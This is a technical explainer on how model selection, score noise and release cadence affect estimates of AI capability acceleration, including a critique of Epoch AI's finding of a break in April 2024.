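# How the choice of models and the pace of releases shape estimates of AI acceleration

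## How a trend in AI progress is built from model releases

Researchers usually estimate how fast AI is improving by giving each model a score, plotting the scores against the models' release dates, and fitting a trend line. If the line gets steeper, they conclude that progress has sped up. Since 2025, several organisations have published such estimates, including Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help.

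The choice of which models to include in a trend line can reverse the result. Suppose eight models came out between January 2024 and January 2026, and five of them beat every earlier model when they were released. A line through those five climbs 6 points a year during 2024 and 12 points a year during 2025, so progress seems to double in speed. With the same scores, a line through all eight climbs 12 points a year and then 6, so progress seems to halve in speed.

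### What the scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. The score separates models only in the middle of its range, because two models of very different ability can both get 0% if the tasks are too hard for them, or 100% if the tasks are too easy, as Epoch AI explains in a plain-language introduction to its method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Models reach the top of the range on most benchmarks within a few years, and on some within months, so no single benchmark can measure a long trend.

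Epoch's answer is to combine many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and e is the constant 2.718. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4): WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning coding tasks, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI,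 while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the formula reproduces the observed scores as closely as possible. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link the tests they took. These links can be sparse, as Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The formula doesn't determine the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score. Epoch therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the difference between them.

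A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so an ECI analysis of "all models" includes only those that have been tested widely enough. The single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Which laboratory holds the record at a given moment can therefore depend on the mix of benchmarks.

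METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR times people doing the tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and runs the model on each task several times. It then fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

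The horizon measures difficulty, and the model may finish a task much faster than the human did. A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original task set. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

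Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithm. A straight line then means a constant doubling time, and if the line becomes twice as steep, the doubling time has halved. Ho and colleagues found that a model's estimated capability on the index predicts the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), so equal steps on the index correspond roughly to equal multiples of the time horizon.

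### Which models become points

The table below lists the eight invented models and their scores on an ECI-like scale. Laboratory A releases main models, small "Mini" versions and one stronger "Pro" version. Laboratories B and C release one model each.

| Release date | Model | Score | Record models | Named-release series | Pooled models | Frontier envelope that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
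| 1 Jan 2024 | A-1 | 120 | yes | yes | yes | 120 |
| 1 Jan 2024 | A-1 Mini | 104 | no | no | yes | 120 |
| 1 Jul 2024 | B-1 | 123 | yes | yes | yes | 123 |
| 1 Jan 2025 | A-2 | 126 | yes | yes | yes | 126 |
| 1 Jan 2025 | C-1 | 120 | no | yes | yes | 126 |
| 1 Jul 2025 | A-2 Pro | 132 | yes | no | yes | 132 |
| 1 Jan 2026 | A-3 | 138 | yes | yes | yes | 138 |
| 1 Jan 2026 | A-3 Mini | 122 | no | no | yes | 138 |

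The **frontier envelope** at a given date is the best score reached by any model counted up to then. **Record models** raise the envelope by scoring higher than every earlier model when they are released. Many authors call them "state of the art (SOTA) on release". According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), 15 of the 28 models tested in METR's original study of March 2025 had that label and were included in the trend.

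Whether a model sets a record depends on which models it is compared with. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI kept separate lists of records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for all other models. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, counts as a record on the non-reasoning list with 137.6 points. It would not be a record on a combined list, because OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. Records can also be set by small margins. In the same data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 holds a record with 162.5 points, but the 161.7 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro fall within Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the true ability of the model that achieved it. This **selection bias of the maximum** affects every method built on records.

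A **named-release series** includes only the main numbered models from chosen laboratories. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this rule to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. In the invented table, with all three laboratories chosen, the rule drops the two Mini models and A-2 Pro, which set a record, but keeps C-1, which did not. **Pooled models** are all released models with a score, good or bad.

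The remaining two methods turn the records into a daily series. One carries the best score forward, so the invented series stays at 120 from January to the end of June 2024 and jumps to 123 on 1 July. The other draws a straight line between consecutive records, which puts 1 April 2024 at about 121.5, a score that no model had. Epoch interpolates because of **release cadence**, meaning how often laboratories release models and how large the step between releases is. A carried-forward series stays flat during a long gap and then jumps, while frequent small releases keep it close to the underlying trend. A laboratory can therefore seem to speed up just by switching from rare large releases to frequent small ones. Interpolation reduces this effect, but it invents values for the days between records.

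### From points to a slope ratio

The usual way to fit a straight line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Analysts normally give every model equal weight, regardless of the time between releases, so a month with many releases affects the line more than a month with few. On 18 September 2024, for example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes, which score between 87 and 119 on the ECI. A pooled fit includes all six models, while a record fit includes none of them because OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 137 six days earlier.

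To look for acceleration, the analyst lets the line bend once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date, T is the **breakpoint**, the date at which the trend may change slope, and a is the line's height at t = 0. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. The **slope ratio** is (b + c)/b, so a value above 1 means acceleration and a value between 0 and 1 means slowdown. Some analysts fix T beforehand, for instance at the arrival of a new kind of model. Others try thousands of dates and keep the one with the smallest squared error. A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit is weak evidence of a real break. Analysts therefore either penalise the extra parameters or check which line better predicts data not used in the fit.

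The formula also forces the two segments to meet at T. If capabilities jumped once and then continued at the old pace, the fit would show part of the jump as a steeper slope. Fitting two separate lines avoids that but needs enough points on each side of T.

For the invented models, a breakpoint fixed at 1 January 2025 gives these results, in points per year:

| Points in the fit | Number of points | Slope in 2024 | Slope in 2025 | Slope ratio |
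|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record models | 5 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Daily best, carried forward | 732 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Daily best, interpolated | 732 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Named-release series | 5 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 5.4 |
| Pooled models | 8 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

A straight line with no break rises 9 points a year whether it is fitted to the record models or the pooled models. Here the choice of models doesn't change the average speed, but it reverses the sign of the estimated acceleration.

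The ratio of 5.4 for the named releases is not very reliable. C-1 has the same date as A-2 but scored six points lower, which lowers the fitted line at the breakpoint, and without A-2 Pro the slope for 2025 depends entirely on A-3. The carried-forward daily series has lower slopes because of how it weights the scores. A-3 is one of five points among the records, but it leads the daily series for only one of 732 days, so its high score has little effect on the slope.

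### What each choice of models is good for

Someone who worries about the most capable system, or who wants to buy it, needs the frontier envelope or the record models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic studies of AI trail behind the technology, uses the envelope, defining the frontier as the model with the highest ECI that was publicly or commercially available on the date of each study. It also defines a cheaper frontier, limited to models that cost at most ten times as much as the least expensive model in the basic tier. Very few researchers can pay any price, and the best affordable model may improve at a different pace from the best model.

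Pooling all the models is useful for tracking the ability of a typical release. The two invented models of January 2024 average 112 points, those of January 2025 average 123 and those of January 2026 average 130, so the typical release gained more in the first year than in the second. The best model gained 6 points and then 12. Both descriptions are correct. The weakness of the pooled line is that the mix of models changes. If laboratories begin to publish many small, cheap models, the average falls even though no existing model has become worse.

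A named-release series tracks the main products of the leading laboratories. It includes flagship models that fail to beat their rivals, which a record series leaves out. However, the analyst must judge which models count as main products, and companies choose names for commercial reasons, so the series may exclude a strong model with "Pro" in its name but include a modest one with a new version number.

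To measure one laboratory's speed, the analyst computes the running maximum from that laboratory's models alone. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) does this for eight laboratories on 24 benchmarks. It sorts each laboratory's results by date, notes the days on which the laboratory's best score rose, and calculates the typical number of months between those days. It leaves out benchmarks on which outsiders keep submitting new results, because the dates of those results have little to do with model releases.

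One laboratory's releases give few data points, and its public scores cover only what outsiders have tested. Anthropic has built its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic, according to *Epoch AI*, an outside writer's page of notes. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable. Slope ratios have no unit, but a difference between Anthropic's ratio and Epoch's may still come from the benchmarks as well as from the choice of models.

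## What taking the best score does when scores are noisy and releases multiply

A trend line through the best scores can bend even when ability improves at a constant rate. Suppose the true ability of new models rises by a constant 10 points a year, on a scale like the ECI. A sound method should give a slope of 10 at every date and a slope ratio of 1. Noise in the scores and changes in the pace of releases can produce different results, and in simple cases the size of each error can be calculated.

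### The best of several noisy scores

A model's score depends partly on luck, because another sample of tasks would have suited it a little better or worse. The usual measure of this noise is its standard deviation, s, roughly the typical distance between a score and the model's true ability. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for almost every ECI score. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide. The interval for OpenAI's o3, from 145.3 to 148.5, therefore implies an s of about 1.0. The interval for Claude Fable 5 implies about 2.0, so 1.5 is a reasonable middle value.

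If n equally able models each get one score with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation s, the highest score exceeds their true ability by s × e(n) on average. e(n) is 0.56 for two models, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16. With s = 1.5, the best of two models scores about 0.8 points too high and the best of eight about 2.1 points too high. The table shows the best score of each year under three assumptions about the number of competing models.

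| Year | True ability | Two models every year | Two models, then eight | Number doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 30 | 30.8 | 32.1 | 32.6 |

With two models every year, the whole line is 0.8 points too high, but its slope is correct. When the number of models grows from two to eight, the best score rises 11.3 points that year instead of 10. If the number then stays at eight, later scores remain 1.3 points higher, but the next year's gain is 10 again. The slope stays too steep only while the number of models keeps growing, and the excess shrinks each year. In the last column, where the number of models doubles each year, the yearly gains are 10.7, 10.6 and 10.5 points.

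For large n, e(n) grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln n). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this approximation to estimate how much a company gains on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, by submitting several private versions of a model and keeping the best result. With noise of 6.34 Arena points and 50 identical versions, the formula gives a gain of 17.7 points, but the exact factor for 50 versions is 2.25, which gives 14.3 points. For two models the approximation is about twice the correct value, so it's a poor guide when comparing the few models at the frontier.

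Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where 173 systems had attempted 500 programming tasks and two shared first place with 79.2%. They drew thousands of random samples of 268 tasks, found the winner on each, and compared its score on that sample with its score on all 500 tasks. The sample score was higher by an average of 0.9 points after rescaling to 500 tasks. As a check, they split the tasks of 14 benchmarks into random halves, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner scored an average of 2.38 points higher on the first half before their correction and 0.73 points higher after it.

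The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Single steps on this leaderboard are therefore about as large as the noise. The seven small rises weren't necessarily luck, though, because each is the difference between two inflated winning scores, so part of the inflation cancels. Inflation is larger on benchmarks with few tasks. It was 3.86 points on a set of 50 instruction-following tasks and 0.09 points on a set of 988 chat tasks, and Xu and colleagues calculate that halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

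### Old scores carried forward

Release cadence can bend a line without any noise at all. Suppose that a new model appears every D years and has exactly the ability that the trend predicts for its release date. A series that carries the best score forward is correct on that day. It then stays flat while the trend keeps climbing, so just before the next release it is 10 × D points behind. The average lag is half of that:

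average lag = slope × D / 2

With yearly releases the lag is 5 points. With a release every seven weeks it is about 0.7 points. (The 13 record models on Epoch AI's list of reasoning models are about seven and a half weeks apart on average.)

Suppose laboratories release a model every year for two years and then every seven weeks for another two. The yearly average of the carried-forward series rises by 10 points, then by 14.3, then by 10. The extra 4.3 points are a one-time catch-up, as the series goes from 5 points behind the trend to 0.7 behind. Fitting a line with a bend where the pace of releases changes gives slopes of 10.1 and 12.5 points a year, which implies a 24% acceleration that didn't happen. The error shrinks with more years of data on both sides of the change, because the same 4.3 points are then a smaller part of the total rise.

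Record models plotted at their release dates don't have this error. In the example, the yearly models score 0 and 10 at the start of years one and two, and the later ones score 20, 21.3, 22.7 and so on, each at the date when the trend reaches that value. All the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 10, whatever the gaps between them. The interpolated daily series in Epoch AI's four-way test of April 2026 would follow the same line. Both methods still assume that companies release models equally soon after finishing them. If companies began to hold finished models back for longer, their points would move to the right and progress would seem to slow for a while.

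### Busy periods and close relatives

Giving every release equal weight affects the fitted line when a group of scores deviates from the trend in the same direction. If every score lay exactly on the trend, any weighting would give the same line.

Suppose one model appears every quarter for four years, and a new benchmark happens to suit any model released in the final quarter, which therefore scores 2 points too high. A line fitted with a bend in the middle of the period then has slopes of 9.9 and 10.4 points a year, a ratio of 1.06. If eight such models appear in that quarter instead of one, the slopes are 9.7 and 11.0, a ratio of 1.14. The false acceleration more than doubles, although the true trend and the error per model are the same.

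One remedy is to keep a single point per quarter, and another is to fit a daily series, which gives each day the same weight. The 732 daily values for the eight invented models of laboratories A, B and C came from only five records, so a formula that treats them as separate observations will make the error bars far too narrow.

Variants of one base model cause a similar problem. A laboratory that publishes four versions of a model over a year, each tuned a little further, can turn one step of 10 points into four steps of 2.5. The line looks smoother, but the four scores share the strengths and weaknesses of the base model, and they will tend to be too high or too low together. If a fit contains k variants of each base model and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the usual formula understates the uncertainty of the slope by this factor:

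√(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The formula is exact when the variants of a base model come out on the same day, and a fair approximation when they come out close together. With four variants and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1.84. Twelve points from three base models then carry about as much information as three or four independent points.

Epoch AI's list of reasoning records includes pairs of closely related models. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 0.45 points above o3, and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.29 above GPT-5. Each counts as a full record, although o3-pro's 90% interval runs from 146.0 to 151.3. Analysts often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the line to many random resamples of the data. Resampling single models treats related models as independent, while resampling whole families of models avoids this mistake.

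### When a lucky score hides later models

Taking the best score treats high and low errors differently. A model that scores too low usually fails to set a record and is left out of the series, while one that scores too high stays in and keeps out every later model that can't beat its inflated score.

Suppose true scores start at 0 and rise by 10 points a year, with a new model released every seven weeks. The first model scores 5 points too high, and later models get exactly their true scores. The next three score 1.3, 2.7 and 4.0, so none sets a record. The one after that, released 28 weeks after the first, sets a record with 5.4. A line through the records rises by 0.4 points in those 28 weeks, or 0.7 points a year, and by 10 points a year afterwards. An analyst who places a breakpoint at the new record will find a slope ratio of 14. In general, the false plateau lasts for the size of the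 error divided by the true rate, so at 10 points a year an error of 2 points hides about ten weeks of progress.

If the chart also contains models from before the lucky one, the error makes the climb too steep, then produces the plateau and finally the bend. An error of 5 points would be rare with s = 1.5, but early models have taken fewer of the same tests and their scores are less certain. GPT-4 may be an example. Its 90% interval is 18 points wide in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A simple check is to delete the suspect record and recompute the running maximum. In the invented case, this brings back the three hidden models and removes the bend.

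The long jump shows the same pattern. Bob Beamon jumped 8.90 metres in 1968, beating the world record by 55 centimetres, with help from the altitude and the strongest wind the rules allowed. Nobody passed the previous record of 8.35 metres again until 1975, according to Pannell Discussions. A chart of world records wouldn't show the 1975 jump, because it was still far below Beamon's.

### What the theory of records adds

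Statisticians have studied sequences of records for more than half a century, mainly for weather and sport. The simplest case is a stationary series, in which nothing improves and each new value is an independent draw from the same distribution. The latest of n values then has a chance of 1/n of being the highest so far, because each of the n values is equally likely to be the highest. As Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains, this holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records among n values is

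1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

If a hundred equally able models are tested in turn, noise will produce about five record scores on average. A list of records always rises, so the rise is not evidence of progress. The frequency of records is more informative, because records become rare when ability stays the same. The hundredth model would have only a 1% chance of setting one. Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* applies this framework to weather records and tests of randomness.

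*Evolution of athletic records* (2007) applies the idea to sport and derives formulas for how much records should improve even when performance stays constant. The full text, *Statistics of records*, treats each year's best result as a draw from an unchanging distribution and takes the highest value so far as the record. Against this baseline, world records showed true improvement in only 20–50% of disciplines. A new record is therefore interesting only if it beats the old one by more than chance would produce.

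#### More contenders

Sports also attract more athletes over time. Yang studied this case in 1975 by letting the number of equally able contenders change between competitions. By the same symmetry as before, the chance that a competition produces a record equals its number of contenders divided by the total so far, including that competition. If two models compete in the first year and eight in the second, the second year has an 80% chance (8 out of 10) of a new record even though the models are no better.

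If the number of contenders grows by a factor a each time, the chance of a new record settles at (a − 1)/a. Yang estimated that the number of athletes grew by a factor of about 1.08 between Olympic Games, which gives a chance of about 7% per event. Olympic records fell much more often than that, so he concluded that population growth wasn't the main cause. The same argument is weaker for AI because the number of models can grow much faster. If it doubled every year, a field without any progress would still set a new record in half of all years, although the table of yearly best scores suggests that these records would be small.

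#### Better contenders

As Smith (1988) noted, most of the early mathematics of records dealt with series that have no trend. Ballerini and Resnick added a trend in 1985, in a model of improving athletes that physicists later called the linear drift model. Each value is the sum of a steadily rising true ability and independent noise. The chance that a new value is a record then settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero, and that level depends on how large the true step between values is relative to the noise.

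Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give an exact solution for noise that follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. After many releases it becomes

share of releases that set a record = 1 − e^(−c/b)

Here c is the true step from one release to the next, and b measures the noise and equals 0.78 × s. The highest of several Gumbel values also follows a Gumbel distribution, so the running maximum is on average b × ln(1/share) above the latest model's true ability, where share is the result of the formula above. The table below uses a true rate of 10 points a year and s = 1.5. Its last column combines the upward error from luck with the lag of a carried-forward series.

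| Time between releases | True step (points) | Releases that set a record | Records per year | Average excess from luck | Carried-forward series compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10.0 | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Six months | 5.0 | 99% | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 68% | 5.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| One week | 0.2 | 15% | 7.9 | 2.2 | +2.1 |

Moving from yearly to seven-weekly releases raises the carried-forward series by about 4.8 points, nearly all of it because the lag disappears. Record models plotted at their release dates rise by only 0.4 points. At the release cadences of recent years, then, lag is a much bigger problem than luck. Luck becomes the bigger problem only if releases are so frequent that each true step is a small fraction of the noise. Normal noise would give a somewhat smaller excess from luck than Gumbel noise, because its upper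 tail is thinner.

The table also shows that more releases don't lead to proportionally more records. Going from a release every seven weeks to one every week multiplies the number of models by seven, but raises the number of records only from 5.1 to 7.9 a year. However many models appear, the number of records can't exceed 10/b, or about 8.6 a year.

With other kinds of noise, one record also changes the chance of the next. In simulations by Franke and colleagues, records in two consecutive steps occurred together less often than independence would predict, which is consistent with a lucky score making the next record harder to set. *On the records* (2017) describes a positive correlation between successive waiting times, so a quick record tends to be followed by another quick one. The two works measure different quantities, but both give reason not to treat the gaps between records as independent.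 *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) also covers random walks, in which each value starts from the previous one. A random walk may describe AI better than a fixed trend, since laboratories often build new models from old ones.

### What makes the effects smaller

Luck has its largest effect when models are equally able, as the calculation above assumes. In practice models differ in ability, and a real advantage often decides which one scores best. Suppose the true abilities of the models in one year have a standard deviation of 3 points, twice the 1.5 points of noise. Going from two models to eight then raises the best score by 2.9 points on average, but only 0.6 points of that is luck. The other 2.3 points are real, because the best of eight models tends to be more able than the best of two. The trend line still shows a one-off rise, which correctly describes the frontier but is a misleading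 guide to how fast any single laboratory is improving.

Errors that models share also reduce the effect of luck. All the models on a leaderboard face the same tasks, so a sample that happens to be easy raises all their scores and doesn't change the winner. The inflation of the winner's score depends only on the noise that differs between models. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the inflation falls from s × e(n) to s × √(1 − ρ) × e(n). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the rise from two contenders to eight is 0.6 points instead of 1.3.

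The results for SWE-bench Verified suggest that this reduction is substantial. A score of 79.2% on 500 random tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Xu and colleagues found that the top 13 systems were statistically hard to tell apart. If those 13 were equally able and had independent errors, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high, but the estimated excess is 0.9 points. Some of the difference comes from real gaps in ability, and some from shared errors, which the method preserves because it resamples whole tasks together with every system's result on them. The two leading systems both run Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, inside different software.

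ECI scores also share another kind of error. Because the scale fixes GPT-5 at 150, the intervals widen with distance from that score, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.1 (score 149.6) to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 (score 162.5). Part of this widening probably reflects uncertainty about how far the scale should stretch above 150. That uncertainty would move Fable 5 and its closest rivals up or down together, so an s of 2.0 overstates how much luck affects which of them scores highest. But if the scale is stretched too far, the whole recent trend will be too steep, whichever models are chosen.

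## Epoch's running maximum and the break of April 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, an acceleration rounded to 90% in the headline. The estimate rests on the 17 models, out of 149, that set a new record. Epoch published every model's score, so anyone can repeat the fit and change one choice at a time. These refits give good support for an acceleration of some kind, but much weaker support for its date or for a sudden break.

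### From 149 models to 17 records

The public index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark scores. For this analysis, Epoch went back to December 2021 and accepted older models with as few as three scores, although every older model at the frontier had at least four. It went no further back because only two models from 2019 and 2020 would have qualified. Adding the older models can shift the other models' scores, but the ranking hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd place.

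Epoch then took the running maximum, which leaves the 17 models below. The last column shows how far each score lies from Epoch's fitted line. Some scores differ by a few tenths from those in the September 2026 edition quoted earlier, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index whenever new results arrive.

| Release date | Record model | ECI | 90% interval | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
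| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 | −5.9 |
| 13 Dec 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 | −1.1 |
| 28 Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 | −1.2 |
| 15 Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 | +6.4 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 | +5.3 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 | −1.9 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 | −2.2 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 | 117.9–130.6 | −2.5 |
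| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 125.2–134.0 | +1.0 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 130.8–138.0 | +0.4 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | +2.2 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | 141.1–146.3 | −0.9 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 | +1.6 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 | 146.9–153.7 | +1.2 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed by the scale | 0.0 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.0–152.5 | −2.2 |
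| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | −0.3 |

Ten of the 17 records come from OpenAI and five from Google or DeepMind. The three oldest models were never released, according to Epoch's data. Without them, the first record is OpenAI's InstructGPT (104.6 points, January 2022). If the break stays in the same place, the slope is 7.8 points a year before it and 15.6 after, and the ratio rises from 1.85 to 2.0.

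### The bent line

Epoch fitted a continuous line with one bend to these 17 points. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, leaving out dates near either end of the period. A bend on 8 April 2024 gave the smallest sum of squared errors, and the resulting line has an R² of 0.965.

A straight line already reaches 0.94, because almost any rising series lies close to some line. To charge the bent line for its extra flexibility, Epoch used two standard measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC):

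AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of quantities estimated from the data. Lower values are better. A straight line has two estimated quantities, its height and slope, and the bent line adds a second slope and the date of the bend. The table also includes a parabola, which Epoch did not fit, and AIC with the usual small-sample correction, 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

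| Curve through the 17 records | k | RSS | AIC | BIC | AIC, small-sample version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 236.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 49.6 |
| Parabola | 3 | 179.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Bent line | 4 | 138.2 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

The evidence ratio of 13.5 is e raised to half the difference between the AIC values of the straight and bent lines. It compares how likely each line is to be the better approximation to the process behind the data, and corresponds to odds of about 93 to 7 in favour of the bend. The Bayes factor of 5.7 is calculated in the same way from BIC. If both lines were considered equally probable beforehand, this factor gives the bent line a probability of about 85%.

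With 17 points and four estimated quantities, the small-sample correction reduces the evidence ratio from 13.5 to 3.8. Even that may overstate the evidence for the bend, because AIC applies the same penalty to the bend's date as to an ordinary slope. Searching through thousands of dates gives more chances to fit an accidental pattern.

The errors are also very uneven, although both criteria assume the same amount of noise throughout. The six records before the break account for about four fifths of the total squared error, and three models (Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) account for three quarters. The typical error is 4.3 points before the break and 1.6 after it.

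The data only weakly determine the date of the break. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Moving the bend to that day gives slopes of 9.1 and 16.8 points a year, again a ratio of 1.85, and lowers R² only from 0.965 to 0.960. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in September, fitting a continuous line would also place the bend too early. Epoch later fitted a separate trend to reasoning models, with a slope of 14 points a year against 6 for other models.

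Epoch corrected its fitting method after publication. Its original procedure shifted the right-hand line after the fit to meet the left-hand one. A commenter pointed out that this could make the right-hand line fit worse than necessary, and Epoch switched to estimating both lines together. The slopes changed by about 0.1 points a year, and the best-fitting break date moved from 9 to 8 April 2024.

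### What the resampling measures

Epoch used two kinds of bootstrap. To test whether the bend was needed, it drew 2,000 random samples of 17 from the original 17 records, allowing repeats, and compared the straight and bent lines on each. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

These percentages overstate the evidence. A sample of 17 drawn with repeats contains about 11 different records on average, and the rest are copies. AIC and BIC count each copy as a new observation, although it repeats the same error, so both accept a more flexible curve too readily. The procedure also measures only how often AIC and BIC select a bend for these particular records. To learn how often they would select one by chance, Epoch would have to run the same test on artificial records that follow a straight line.

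To estimate the uncertainty of the slopes, Epoch resampled the whole dataset, found the records again and refitted the bent line. The middle 90% of the results ran from 6 to 11 points a year before the break and from 13 to 18 after it. The slope ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1, and the date of the break from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The lower end of the ratio is clearly above 1, which is the strongest part of Epoch's statistical case.

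This method handles luck better because it recomputes the maximum for each sample. Each model has a 37% chance of being absent from a given sample. When Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) is absent, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) sets a record a month later. A model with an inflated score therefore can't block its successors in every sample. However, the recomputed maximum can never exceed the original, and it falls furthest where a record model had no close rival.

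Both bootstraps resample individual models, so they treat closely related ones such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro as independent. Eight of the 11 records since the break come from OpenAI. If the 17 records carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the evidence ratio would fall from 13.5 to about 2, even without the small-sample correction. Resampling whole model families would widen the intervals, but there are so few families before 2024 that some samples would have almost no data on one side of the break.

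### How much depends on the oldest models

The slope before the break depends heavily on four models released within 14 weeks, from Gopher to GPT-3.5. Their 90% intervals are 18 to 33 points wide, compared with 5 points for o3, but the fit gives all models equal weight. Epoch AI warned in its announcement that index scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

If all four true scores were 5 points lower than estimated, the slope before the break would be 10.6 instead of 8.3, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. If they were 5 points higher, the slope would be 6.1 and the ratio would rise to 2.6. Errors in the same direction are plausible because these models took few tests and share many of them. For three of the four, the interval extends much further below the estimate than above it, as with Gopher's, which extends 22 points below and 5.5 above. Taken at face value, these asymmetric intervals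 make a smaller acceleration more likely than a larger one.

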